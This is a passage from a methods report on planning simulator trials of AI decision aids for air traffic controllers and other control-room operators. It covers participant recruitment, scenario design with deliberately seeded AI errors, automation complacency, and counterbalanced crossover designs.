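An AI aid trained on traffic from one real sector may give poor advice in an invented one, which has no recorded traffic to train on. If developers train it on simulated traffic instead, the trial tests a different model from the one the provider will install. Controllers working in their own sector can also spot bad advice because they know which flights usually ask for a shortcut and where the wind causes trouble. In an unfamiliar sector, they have less to check the advice against and may rely on it more.

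The Braunschweig trial used a real sector that its participants did not know. Tools that point out conflicts may help people without local knowledge more than controllers who have watched the same routes for ten years. If a trial will inform a decision about a particular centre, at least some runs should use that centre's airspace and controllers.

The people around the controller are part of the simulator too. According to Harvey and colleagues, pseudo-pilots usually comply too readily and speak too clearly. They suggest using real pilots, scripts or synthetic voices to make the radio traffic more realistic. In Braunschweig, simulated pilots and neighbours let mistakes pass, which inflated the error counts in both conditions. Such inflation may not cancel out when the conditions are compared. Suppose controllers make ten mistakes an hour without an aid, and real pilots would catch eight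 of them. If the aid prevents five of those eight, the simulator count falls from ten to five. In live traffic, two uncaught mistakes an hour would remain with or without the aid.

### Whom to recruit

The participants should resemble the people who will use the aid, a property Harvey and colleagues call participant fidelity. O'Hara and colleagues ask for a sample of licensed operators that varies in the ways that could affect performance, including qualifications, skill, experience and age. A provider with three centres might group the controllers at each centre by experience (under five years, five to fifteen, and over fifteen) and invite two from each of the nine groups. These eighteen people would be more informative than eighteen veterans from the centre next to the laboratory. If the aid uses machine learning, the sample should include controllers from centres that supplied no training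 data.

Where people work in crews, the organisers should recruit whole crews, because an aid can change who tells what to whom. A nuclear crew, for example, includes a shift supervisor, reactor operators and often a technical adviser. O'Hara and colleagues want evaluators to cover normal staffing, minimum staffing and shift handovers. An aid that works well with a full crew may take too much attention when one person is missing.

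Several convenient ways of finding participants introduce bias:

- **Volunteers.** People who put their names down for an AI trial may be keener on new technology than their colleagues. O'Hara and Wachtel warn against relying on volunteers only.
- **Designers.** Harvey and colleagues note that people who helped to develop a tool may judge it too kindly or too harshly. They would rather use them to plan the exercise.
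- **Repeat participants.** Someone who took part in earlier evaluations knows the aid and the simulator better than a new user will.
- **Hand-picked crews.** Managers like to send their best people, whose results may not hold for everyone else.

Consent rules make participation voluntary, so some self-selection will remain. The organisers can limit it by drawing names at random from the duty roster, inviting those controllers to take part during working hours and reporting how many declined. They need to start early, since controllers are hard to release from duty. When the aid is ready for use, they should also check that the sample still represents the workforce, because the provider may have changed its qualification requirements since the trial.

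### Experts and students in the ARTIMATION study

Student controllers are much easier to recruit than licensed ones. The European project ARTIMATION compared students with experienced controllers at ENAC in Toulouse, using an aid that solves conflicts with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones and recombines them until it has a good solution. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of presenting the result in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. The "black box" showed only the recommended paths and instructions. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red ones where it would meet a conflict. The storyboard explained the solution step by step and showed how late the controller could still act.

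Eleven experts and ten students took part, although the paper's abstract reverses the two numbers. The students, aged 22 on average, were about to leave for their first control centre. For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of traffic in a fictitious sector and then studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would choose and filled in a questionnaire. Each saw three conflicts per display, the first as a warm-up, in an order that varied between participants. Sensors recorded brain activity and skin conductance.

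Students gave the aid better marks almost throughout. They reported significantly more trust in the advice, found the displays more usable and acceptable, and expected more benefit for their work. Average ratings of how well people understood how the advice came about, on a scale from 1 to 5, followed the same pattern:

| Display | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black box | 4.0 | 4.4 |
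| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Both groups ranked the displays in the same order here, with the students rating them about half a point higher. On acceptability, however, the rankings did not match. The experts rated the black box significantly above both other displays, while the students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. In the interviews, all eleven experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. When asked which tool they would like to use in future, six students chose the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

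The interviews suggest a reason for the gap. Experts compared each proposal with their own solution and expected the AI's to be better. Some noticed that the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas they would rather spread small detours over several flights than penalise one heavily. Students gave the AI's proposal the same weight as their own and more often began to doubt themselves when the two differed. The result of a trial testing whether controllers catch bad advice could therefore depend on whether the participants are students or experts.

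A second paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), analyses electrical brain activity recorded through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) for the black box and the heat map only. The workload index is the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head, which rises with mental effort, divided by the strength of alpha waves further back, which falls with effort. The index was significantly lower with the heat map than with the black box (p = 0.034), and the researchers found no sign that this effect differed between experts and students (p = 0.939). An acceptance index, based on the difference in alpha waves between the right and left sides of the forehead, did not differ significantly between displays or groups.

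With 21 people, the study could miss a fairly large difference between students and experts, so it doesn't establish that students can replace experts for measuring workload but not for collecting opinions. Cartocci and colleagues call their results exploratory. They also report that people were more willing to use the heat map, while Hurter and colleagues, who combined the same two questions, found the black box more acceptable. The participants in the two papers match in number, age, sex and job history, so they are almost certainly the same people. Until someone explains the contradiction, neither result is a good basis for choosing a display.

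The "experts" are not an ideal sample of working controllers either. Seven were instructors at ENAC, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. O'Hara and Wachtel give instructors as an example of unsuitable substitutes for operators. The instructors also worked for the institution that helped develop the aid, though they still criticised it. Nobody controlled live simulated traffic. Participants had one conflict to think about, with no radio calls or other aircraft to deal with, and several warned that the heat map could hide important information on a busy radar screen. The lower workload index may not be repeated in a real-time simulation.

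Students are still useful before the main trial. They can rehearse the procedure, find confusing labels and reveal that a questionnaire takes too long, without using up any of the few available controllers. Their results should not decide whether an aid passes, especially on trust, acceptance or the handling of wrong advice. If a trial has to include students, the organisers should report their results separately, because an average over eleven experts and ten students does not represent any provider's workforce.

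### Research platforms for grids, railways and air traffic

Much AI for control rooms is developed in simulators that researchers built for algorithms. AI4REALNET, a European project running from October 2023 to March 2027, uses three such simulators, all open-source. Its partners include the grid operators RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands.

Grid2Op simulates a power grid. One configuration has 118 substations and 186 lines, according to the project report *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, while the French grid has more than 25,000 substations. Time advances in five-minute steps, so a day has 288 steps. Marot (2022) points out that human operators also work with snapshots every five minutes, but he describes other rules that make the task resemble a game. The player can take one action per step, has two steps to react to an overloaded line and must wait three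 steps before using the same equipment again.

Flatland reduces a railway to trains on a two-dimensional grid. Every train receives one command per step, and a fault stops a train for several steps. BlueSky, which TU Delft began developing in 2013, comes closer to an air traffic simulator. It has a worldwide navigation database and can use performance data for 295 aircraft types and connect to separate controller displays and pseudo-pilot stations.

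These platforms are well suited to training an AI and comparing algorithms, but they don't reproduce the work of a control room. Grid operators pass on switching instructions by telephone and coordinate with colleagues, substations and other companies. They also work with many separate applications on several screens, as Bessa notes in *AINETUS*. A person who chooses an action in Grid2Op does none of this. Under the rating method, Grid2Op may score well for a question about which algorithm relieves overloaded lines but badly for one about whether an operator has time to read the advice.

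AI4REALNET is trying to narrow the gap by using InteractiveAI, an interface that shows the network, warns of risks and offers the AI's suggestions. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, including measures of workload and trust. The project plans to produce its results in two validation campaigns, according to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*. Bessa gives April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the components at RTE.

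In air traffic, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a platform closer to operations. Qualified controllers can watch an AI agent at work, question it, step in and replay what happened. The platform includes the training exercises from the NATS examination described earlier. It can run a single sector at about fifty times real speed, so developers can search many hours of traffic for weak spots before they involve a controller. Carvell and colleagues see a frequent mismatch between academic versions of air traffic control and the real work, and such a platform should reduce it.

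Only one of the AI4REALNET publications listed on CORDIS appears to evaluate an aid with professional operators, who tried it in their own control room. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studies GridOptions, a tool at TenneT that suggests several ways to prevent overloads during the next 24 hours and gives evidence for and against each. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part. In a guided exercise with eleven small tasks, four operators made no mistakes and needed no help, and the other four finished with some help. The average score was 90 out of 100.

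The workload and usability figures come from only three of the eight operators. The researchers chose two who had done excellently in the first exercise, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and a third who had done less well. The usability score was 91.7 out of 100 and the workload score was 0. Both might have been worse with all eight, since the operators who had needed the most help may well have found the tool harder to use. Viebahn and colleagues offer the scores as a baseline for future tools, but no later tool can improve on a workload of 0. They acknowledge that a more stressful situation might give other results, and that the test included no case in which the AI offered a poor solution.

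## Writing scenarios, including ones where the AI is wrong

The operators who tried GridOptions at TenneT never had to reject a poor suggestion, because the exercise included none. Controllers in a trial can respond only to the situations written for them, so the choice of scenarios partly determines the result.

### From the question to a sample of situations

Harvey and colleagues want the research question to determine the scenarios. A comparison of a learned conflict adviser with a rule-based one, for instance, needs several conflicts in each run, with enough time for each to develop. It also needs traffic in which the two advisers sometimes disagree, because otherwise controllers would get the same advice from both. Developers can check for disagreements in advance by running the draft traffic through both advisers.

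No trial can cover every situation, so the organisers have to take a sample. O'Hara and Wachtel sample nuclear scenarios along three dimensions, which translate to air traffic roughly as follows:

| Dimension | In a nuclear plant | In air traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant conditions | Transients, accidents, several failures at once | Peaks, thunderstorms, closed airspace, a radar fault during a storm |
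| Personnel tasks | Actions critical to safety, work by procedure, diagnosis from contradictory evidence, coordination with staff elsewhere | Resolving conflicts, routine handovers, working out why an aircraft is not climbing as instructed, coordination with neighbouring sectors |
| Situational factors | A second fault behind the first, taking over from automation, sudden changes in workload, fatigue | A second conflict during the first, loss of the aid, the lull after a peak, the end of a night shift |

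The situational factors include "error-forcing contexts", situations designed to provoke a mistake in thinking. An air traffic scenario might contain two aircraft with nearly identical call signs, or a flight that stays level where flights on its route normally descend.

One scenario can cover several entries in the table. For example, a thunderstorm closes a route, the controller has to agree new handovers with the neighbouring sector, and a conflict develops during the call. The organisers can mark which entries each scenario covers and look for gaps. To decide which gaps matter, nuclear evaluators can use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how much different combinations of failures contribute to the risk of an accident. Air traffic providers can use their incident reports. O'Hara and Wachtel warn against testing only the accidents the designers planned for. The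 equivalent mistake with an AI aid would be to script only the kinds of conflict that are common in its training data.

Organisers should not assume they know whether a situational factor, such as fatigue, will make controllers check the AI more or less carefully. In a laboratory experiment, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked a decision aid more carefully than rested people did, but performed worse on a secondary task.

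Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation*, applied the three dimensions to a new turbine control system at an American nuclear plant. The guidance suits new plants better than small upgrades, so they concentrated on tasks that the upgrade affected. Specialists from the Norwegian Institute for Energy Technology who had not worked on the design drafted the scenarios, and people who knew the plant then corrected and extended them. This made the scenarios less likely to favour the design's strengths. The team also tried to avoid scenarios that designers or trainers had already used, but found it hard to invent completely new ones for such a limited system.

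Selecting scenarios requires expert judgment even with a formal procedure. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, sponsored one for expert systems, an older form of AI that reasons from written rules. It worked on two systems used in the nuclear industry, provided that an experienced nuclear engineer made the final selection. The project also suggested generating scenarios directly from the system's rules. A learned model has no written rules, so its developers would have to search recorded or simulated traffic for situations in which it performs badly.

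### Building the traffic and scripting the events

Most scenario writers start from recorded traffic. In *Designing Scenarios for Controller-in-the-Loop Air Traffic Simulations*, Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues describe how a NASA laboratory did this for arrivals at Phoenix. They looked for periods with heavy arrivals, filtered out irrelevant flights and corrected routes, speeds and altitudes one aircraft at a time. One finished scenario contained 338 flights, and the whole effort took about three months.

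Real controllers have already resolved the conflicts in recorded traffic, which is a drawback when testing a conflict adviser. Kupfer and colleagues had a related problem, because their recordings included the effects of instructions given for unknown reasons. They kept the general pattern of traffic but did not reproduce those instructions, because they were studying how the participants would control the traffic. For a conflict adviser, scenario writers can put the flights back on their filed routes, see which conflicts appear, and add others where the sample requires them.

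Flights also need to enter the simulation well before they reach the test sectors, because both the controller and an aid that predicts conflicts five minutes ahead need the lead time. Some aircraft in the Phoenix recordings first appeared at the edge of the test sectors, so Kupfer and colleagues moved the starting points of those flights back along their routes.

The next step is to script the events. O'Hara and Wachtel ask for a script that fixes the starting conditions, each event and its trigger, communication with people outside the room, and the conditions for ending the run. In air traffic the triggers have to be flexible, as they were in Braunschweig. An entry might read: "Between minutes 18 and 21, the pilot of flight 7 asks to climb. If flight 7 is already climbing, the pilot of flight 9 asks instead."

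Harvey and colleagues would start a run with a normal traffic load and have an expert brief the participant, as a colleague does at a shift change. The run can stop in the middle of a conflict. They consider it wasteful to let traffic build up slowly and fade away at the end, as many scenario writers do, because this can take up to 15 minutes at each end of an hour-long run.

Every set of scenarios should include a quiet period right after a peak. According to Harvey and colleagues, earlier simulations showed that controllers often make errors just as traffic begins to drop, because the work suddenly seems simpler and they become less vigilant. MITRE, an American research organisation, also lists the reaction after high stress among the risky periods in its review of research on failure detection. A script might therefore have twenty minutes of heavy traffic, a rapid fall to half that level,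 and two aircraft slowly converging a few minutes later. Having the aid miss a conflict at this point is also revealing. A team that excludes the end of each run from its analysis, as the Braunschweig team did, has to place the lull earlier.

### Comparable but not recognisable

To compare conditions fairly, the organisers need scenarios of equal difficulty. The easiest way to get them is to use the same traffic twice, but controllers may then remember where the conflicts are. Changing the call signs can help, but Harvey and colleagues warned in 2003 that this is "not always adequate", because controllers also remember traffic patterns.

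In Braunschweig, Hunger and colleagues relied mainly on new call signs to keep controllers from recognizing repeated traffic. Each member of a pair worked the heavy traffic three times in two days, twice with a partner and once alone with the tools. Scripted events had time windows and each sick passenger was on a different aircraft, which made recognition harder, but the planned conflicts came from the flight plans and did not change. A controller who remembered one could have resolved it early with or without a tool. Varying the order of scenarios between pairs can spread this advantage across the conditions but does not remove it.

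Kupfer and colleagues also gave each version of their scenarios new call signs and ran the versions in different winds. The controllers still got better at handling the traffic, and their workload fell, so the team added six flights to the arrival rush in one set of scenarios and five in the other. Enough runs remained to use each of the eight versions once at the higher traffic level. The runs do not show whether the improvement came from recognising the traffic or from general practice.

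A better method is to keep the difficulty constant and change how the scenario looks. Harvey and colleagues suggest matching the number of aircraft, the mix of types, the number of conflicts, the routes and the conflict geometry, meaning the angles at which aircraft meet and whether they are climbing, descending or level. In an invented sector, the writers can then flip or rotate the whole map. Flipping it top to bottom turns an aircraft that climbs from the south and crosses an eastbound flight at a right angle into one that climbs from the north, with the same timing and distances.

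Flipping the map from left to right is riskier. In most airspace, eastbound and westbound flights use different altitudes, so every aircraft would end up at an altitude meant for the opposite direction. Developers also have to flip the wind. An AI aid trained on real routes may give worse advice for their mirror image, so developers should run both versions through the aid without a controller and compare the advisories. If the advisories differ, the scenarios are not equivalent for this trial, even if controllers find them equally hard.

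In a real sector, nobody can mirror the routes. The writers can instead choose two recorded periods with similar traffic, or move a conflict to a different pair of routes. Small random changes to entry times also make traffic harder to memorise, and Kupfer and colleagues used them for training runs. But such changes can remove a conflict. Take two level aircraft flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, that would reach the same crossing point at the same moment and at right angles. If one enters a minute late, the closest distance between them is

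8 / √2 ≈ 5.7 nautical miles,

which is more than the required 5, so the conflict has disappeared. The writers should therefore shift both aircraft in a planned conflict by the same amount.

Scenarios with matching counts may still differ in difficulty. Harvey and colleagues saw a great need for an agreed measure of complexity, and recommended that experts compare the scenarios during rehearsals. A more direct check is to ask a few controllers from outside the trial to work all the scenarios without the aid. If they rate one scenario as much harder than the others or make most of their mistakes in it, the writers should revise it.

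### Rehearsing the script

The first rehearsal can run without a controller, to check that every planned conflict occurs at the planned time and that no others appear. Then people who know the airspace should control the traffic. Kupfer and colleagues held several full-day rehearsals and a long meeting with two recently retired controllers, who explained practices that the recordings didn't show.

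Their tests also uncovered strange behaviour by the simulated aircraft. A few descended to meet an altitude restriction and then climbed back up. Others approached Albuquerque and never landed, because the software had confused the airport with a radio beacon of the same name. Such errors would seriously distort a trial of a conflict adviser, because the aid might warn of conflicts that no real aircraft would cause, and the controllers would learn to distrust it for faults in the simulator. The rehearsal should therefore include the aid, and someone should trace every unexpected advisory to its cause.

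### Six ways for the aid to fail

The scripted events that Hunger and colleagues list for Braunschweig include a failed data link but no wrong advice from a tool. Such a trial shows how controllers work with tools that function, and leaves open what happens when the tools are wrong. A seeded error, meaning a wrong or missing advisory that the organisers have placed in the scenario on purpose, can fill this gap. AI aids can fail in at least six ways that are worth scripting:

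| Failure | Example | What the script needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advisory | A climb that resolves one conflict and creates another | The other aircraft visible on the radar |
| Missed conflict | No warning about two converging aircraft | Enough time to notice and resolve it unaided |
| Late advice | A warning one minute ahead instead of five | Other work that occupies the controller until then |
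| Plausible but inefficient advice | A safe detour of 40 miles where 10 would do | A better solution that experts agree on |
| Loss of the aid | Advisories stop during a peak | Traffic that a controller can handle without it |
| Input unlike the training data | A closed border sends traffic along unfamiliar routes | The aid's own output, whatever it is |

For the first four, the organisers usually need software that can replace the aid's output with a scripted advisory. Waiting for the aid to make an error on its own is more realistic but unreliable, because a controller who turned an aircraft ten minutes earlier may have prevented the situation in which the error occurs. The scripted error should resemble one that this aid makes, because an absurd suggestion, such as a descent into a mountain, would mainly test whether the controller is paying attention. Developers can collect real errors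 from tests on recorded traffic and copy their form.

To test how a learned model handles unfamiliar input, the organisers should change the traffic or the weather and leave its output unaltered, because nobody knows in advance exactly how the model will respond. They can find out beforehand roughly what the aid does, but its advice may vary with each controller's actions. Its errors may also come in clusters, because whatever caused the first one is still present when the next advisory appears.

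Errors should also vary in how easy they are to notice. Studies in MITRE's review found that people quickly noticed failures that soon produced large deviations. If all the errors were this obvious, controllers would seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Inefficient advice is the hardest to notice because it causes no alarm or infringement. The only sign may be extra distance flown, which a trial that counts only infringements will miss.

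Every seeded error needs a matching case in the baseline runs, where controllers work without the aid. If five of twelve controllers overlook a conflict that the aid failed to report, the conflict may have been hard to see. The organisers can conclude that the aid contributed to the misses only if controllers without it find the same conflict more often. For a wrong advisory, the matching case is the same pair of aircraft with no advice.

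### Complacency and the first failure

People who work with a reliable aid may stop checking it carefully, which researchers call complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure its effect on performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

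After about 20 minutes, participants using a system with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those using one whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well with either system. Organisers would therefore learn little from a seeded error in an otherwise empty scenario. The controller needs radio calls, handovers and other aircraft to deal with at the same time.

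The timing of even a single failure can affect whether people notice it. In another flight simulation, the automation failed only once in a half-hour session, and more participants noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten.

The clearest numbers on the first failure come from a laboratory simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Participants learned to diagnose faults such as a leaking valve and passed a test before continuing. Of four groups of fourteen, three then used an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and one worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, over three 40-minute blocks, and then got one wrong. Participants could request the readings needed to disprove the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

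Eighteen of the 42 people with the aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Without the aid, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. Yet 11 of the 18 had called up every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who caught the error slowed down. The researchers suspected that these 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in. Similarly, a controller who glances at both aircraft before accepting an advisory may not really have checked it.

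In a related process-control experiment, an aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Both failures made performance worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while losing the aid mainly slowed people down. If a simulator study has room for only one kind of failure, wrong advice is probably more informative than switching off the aid, which is easier to arrange but tests a milder problem.

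Some professionals keep using automation even while it is failing. MITRE (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which participants could hand a sorting task to an automatic system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Among students, the proportion using the automation did not drop after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

These results do not give a miss rate for air traffic control because the tasks were simple or artificial, most participants were not professional operators, and the failures were scripted rather than produced by a learned model. Working controllers can take part in such research. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman studied how a conflict aid affected experienced controllers' performance and workload. But replications with a learned aid and professional controllers are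 hard to find. They would be valuable because a learned model may be right for weeks and then wrong several times in an hour when conditions change. It may also get worse gradually, and research on such unannounced decline suggests that detection depends on both how far reliability has fallen and how long someone has been watching.

The experiments favour long runs with an error near the end. Braarud and colleagues instead preferred short scenarios aimed at the relevant tasks, partly because observers can concentrate on a few things at a time. Short scenarios work well for finding confusing displays, but they are too short to test complacency unless the controllers work through several in a row with the aid performing correctly in all of them.

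### When errors are too rare to study

A good aid seldom makes mistakes, so its mistakes are hard to study. If 5% of its advisories are wrong and each run contains eight, the expected number of errors is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per run, or 1.6 in four runs. The chance that four runs contain no error is 0.95³² ≈ 19%. To see ten errors, the organisers need 10 / 0.4 = 25 runs on average. They would need about 36 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least ten. If only 1% of advisories are wrong, the average rises to 125 runs.

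Even ten errors is a small number. If they occur at random, several may involve distant aircraft that would never have come into conflict, and one controller may see four errors while another sees none.

Making the aid wrong more often provides more errors to study, but it also changes how controllers use the aid. With two errors among eight advisories, five runs provide ten errors. However, controllers who see a quarter of the advice fail will soon check every advisory or ignore the aid altogether. The organisers then have data about a less reliable aid than any that would be installed.

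The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers catch 90% of wrong advisories in a trial where a quarter of advisories are wrong, but only 60% at work, where one in twenty is. A provider might multiply the real error rate by the trial's miss rate and expect controllers to wrongly follow 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of all advisories. The true figure would be 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, four times as high. A high error rate in the trial also makes the aid look less useful than it is, because controllers spend time on checks they would not make at work.

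The alternatives have costs of their own:

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More runs at the real error rate | Controllers treat the aid much as they would at work | Many days in the simulator, with errors at random moments |
| Higher error rate | Many errors in few runs | More checking and less use of the aid than in operation |
| One seeded error per controller, after a long correct period | Closest to the first failure in service | One observation per person, which nobody can repeat |
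| Short recorded situations with many errors | Cheap comparison of different kinds of error | No competing work, and participants expect errors |
| Separate session with many errors after the main runs | Leaves the main comparison undisturbed | Extra time, and results only for controllers on their guard |

A single late error per controller is the best way to study the first failure, but the number of correct advisories before it should depend on the aid's error rate. An aid that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of getting 18 advisories right in a row (0.95¹⁸), and a much longer run without errors would make controllers trust it more than they would in service. For an aid that is wrong 1% of the time, 18 correct advisories is a short run.

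The aid's record includes its performance during practice. In earlier research, people who had experienced an aid's failures during training were less complacent with it afterwards. If the provider plans to show controllers the aid's typical mistakes before introducing it, the participants should see them too. Otherwise, showing them on the training day would make the trial too favourable.

A trial with twelve controllers could combine two of these approaches. In the main runs, the aid works at its normal error rate, and the organisers record any natural errors. The last run contains one serious seeded error, such as a missed conflict in the lull after a peak. Each controller also faces the same conflict without the aid in a mirrored scenario. This gives twelve reactions to a failure that the controllers had no special reason to expect at that moment. A separate session on another day presents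 several examples of each kind of error. The organisers can use this session to learn which errors are hardest to spot, but they should not pool its results with the twelve reactions from the main runs or use them to estimate how often controllers will miss errors at work.

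## Controlling for learning and order effects

In the plan just described, each of the twelve controllers meets the same kind of conflict once with the aid and once without it. The second condition has an advantage because the controller has had more practice by then. Practice changes at least four things, and no single remedy works for all of them.

### Four kinds of learning

Controllers get better at using the simulator, such as finding the menus and judging how long the pseudo-pilots take to reply. They also come to know the sector or plant, and may remember the scenario. They get better at using the aid too, and learn which advisories to double-check.

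| What improves | Which condition gains | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill with the simulator | Both, more in later runs | Practice runs, then counterbalancing |
| Knowledge of the sector or plant | Both, more in later runs | Training to a set standard, then counterbalancing |
| Memory of the scenario | Whichever reuses the traffic | Different scenarios of equal difficulty |
| Skill with the aid | The treatment, and sometimes later baseline runs | Training to a set standard, or separate groups |

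Counterbalancing means giving different participants the conditions in different orders, so that each condition benefits equally from practice. It cannot make up for too little practice with the aid. Controllers arrive with thousands of hours on something like today's system and may have had only a day with the aid. If a day is too short, the aid will look worse than it is, regardless of the order of conditions.

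Harvey and colleagues also recommend blocking, which means grouping runs into blocks, such as days, and comparing conditions within each block. If every day contains every condition, a bad night's sleep or an afternoon of simulator faults affects all of them. Rest breaks reduce fatigue and give short-lived habits from the last run time to fade, but controllers will still remember the scenario afterwards.

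### The arithmetic of a two-run trial

Medical researchers call a trial in which each participant tries both treatments a crossover. For a controller's response time in one run, the usual model is

y = m + s + p + t + c + e

Here m is the overall average, s is how much slower or faster this controller is than average, p is the effect of the period (first or second run), t is the effect of the condition, c is the carry-over from the previous run (zero in the first run), and e is chance variation. Comparing each controller's two runs removes s, but the order of the runs has to be chosen to control for p and c.

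Suppose the aid has no true effect, and practice alone cuts the average response time from 20 seconds in the first run to 17 in the second. The apparent benefit of the aid then depends on the order of the runs:

| Order of runs | Average without the aid | Average with the aid | Apparent benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone starts with the baseline | 20 | 17 | 3 seconds |
| Half start with each condition | (20 + 17) / 2 = 18.5 | (17 + 20) / 2 = 18.5 | None |
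| The same, but using the aid first slows later unaided work by 2 seconds | (20 + 19) / 2 = 19.5 | (17 + 20) / 2 = 18.5 | 1 second |

In the last row, controllers who start with the aid might get out of the habit of scanning for conflicts themselves. Their unaided run then takes 19 seconds instead of 17, which makes the aid look better than it is. Carry-over can also make the aid look worse than it is. If the aid teaches controllers a quicker way to resolve conflicts, and they keep using that method in the unaided run, the baseline improves. The error is half the difference between the two carry-overs, so counterbalancing removes carry-over only if it is equally strong in both directions, which organisers seldom have grounds to assume.

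Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, found the same error in simulated data. They generated 4,000 trials of 32 participants for each of several settings, with a true benefit of 2 points and a carry-over of 1 point. The standard analysis gave an average benefit of 1.5. Adding a carry-over term to the model raised the average to 2.0, but in one setting the share of trials that detected the benefit fell from 63% to 43%. The loss was smaller, from 75% to 68%, where each participant's first two measurements were closely related and the model allowed for this. One of those two measurements was taken before any treatment, which is a good reason to begin a controller trial with a measured run that isn't counted in either condition's results.

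Testing for carry-over first and ignoring it if the test finds nothing is unreliable, because the test compares different people. In the example, the two runs add up to 37 seconds for controllers who start with the baseline and 39 for those who start with the aid, and the 2-second difference is the carry-over. If controllers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the difference in these totals between two groups of six has a standard error of about 3.5 seconds, so the test will usually miss a carry-over of 2. Using only the first runs avoids carry-over (both groups take 20 seconds, so there is no false benefit), but it discards half the data and also compares different people.

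Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off. Sparrow and colleagues found that most crossover trials in Parkinson's disease had such a gap but did not assess whether it was long enough. A skill may not wear off however long the gap is. In a trial they reanalysed, patients who trained their balance for three months improved from 21.4 to 25.0 points on a balance test, and still scored 24.1 after returning to usual care. Patients who had usual care first went from 20.6 to 20.2, then rose to 22.3 after training. Averaging the two groups' differences between scores after training and after usual care gives training a benefit of only 1.5 points, because the first group kept most of its gain. Controllers may likewise keep what they learn from an aid when they later work without it.

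### Balanced orders for four conditions

With four conditions there are 24 possible orders, but four of them are enough to balance the most important effects:

| Group | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each row moves every letter in the row above one place along the alphabet, with D becoming A. Every condition appears once in each column, so each is tested equally often in first runs, when controllers are unpractised, and in last runs, when they are tired. Each condition also immediately follows every other condition exactly once. For example, B follows A in group 1, D in group 3 and C in group 4. Statisticians call this a balanced Latin square.

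Each of the four orders must be used equally often to keep the design balanced, so the number of participants has to be a multiple of four. With twelve controllers, each order has three. With ten, two orders would have three controllers and the others two, so some conditions would come first more often than others. A replacement for someone who drops out should take over that person's order. If controllers work in crews, the number of crews has to be a multiple of four. An odd number of conditions generally needs twice as many orders as conditions, according to the online tool *Balanced Latin Square Generator*. A trial comparing today's system, a rule-based adviser and the full aid would therefore need six orders.

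A balanced square does not remove every order effect. Let D be the aid, and suppose again that using it slows the next run by 2 seconds. D comes before C in group 1, before B in group 3 and before A in group 4, so each of the other conditions has one slowed run in four. Their averages rise by half a second, while D's does not change because D never follows itself, so the aid still appears half a second faster than it should relative to the other conditions. The square also does not account for effects that last longer than one run.

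Repeating the last condition in a fifth run (ABDCC, BCADD and so on) means that every condition also follows itself once. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026) call such a design strongly balanced in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, and it lets them include a separate carry-over term for each treatment in their model. A fifth run is probably worth the time if the organisers expect using the aid to change how controllers later work without it.

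Nuclear evaluators face a related problem with scenarios, because a crew may pick up a clue in one that helps in the next. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of operators who realise that they should have looked at a certain reading, and check it straight away next time. They suggest a Latin square for three crews, with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each scenario comes first, second and third once, but B comes straight after A for two of the three crews, so most crews would start B with any clue that A contains. With six crews, the organisers could add the reversed orders CBA, ACB and BAC, and B would then come straight after A and straight after C equally often.

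When there are more scenarios than one crew can work through, each crew should get a similar mix. O'Hara and colleagues imagine a weak crew that gets all the easy scenarios and a strong crew that gets all the hard ones. Both pass and the design seems sound, but the weak crew might have failed if the two had swapped scenarios.

Harvey and colleagues suggest randomising the order, but in small groups this can easily leave the orders unbalanced. If six crews each toss a coin to decide which of two conditions comes first, there is a 22% chance that at least five will start with the same one. O'Hara and colleagues make the same point about assigning scenarios, and prefer to balance them deliberately. Organisers can combine the two methods by fixing a balanced set of orders and then drawing lots to decide which crew gets which.

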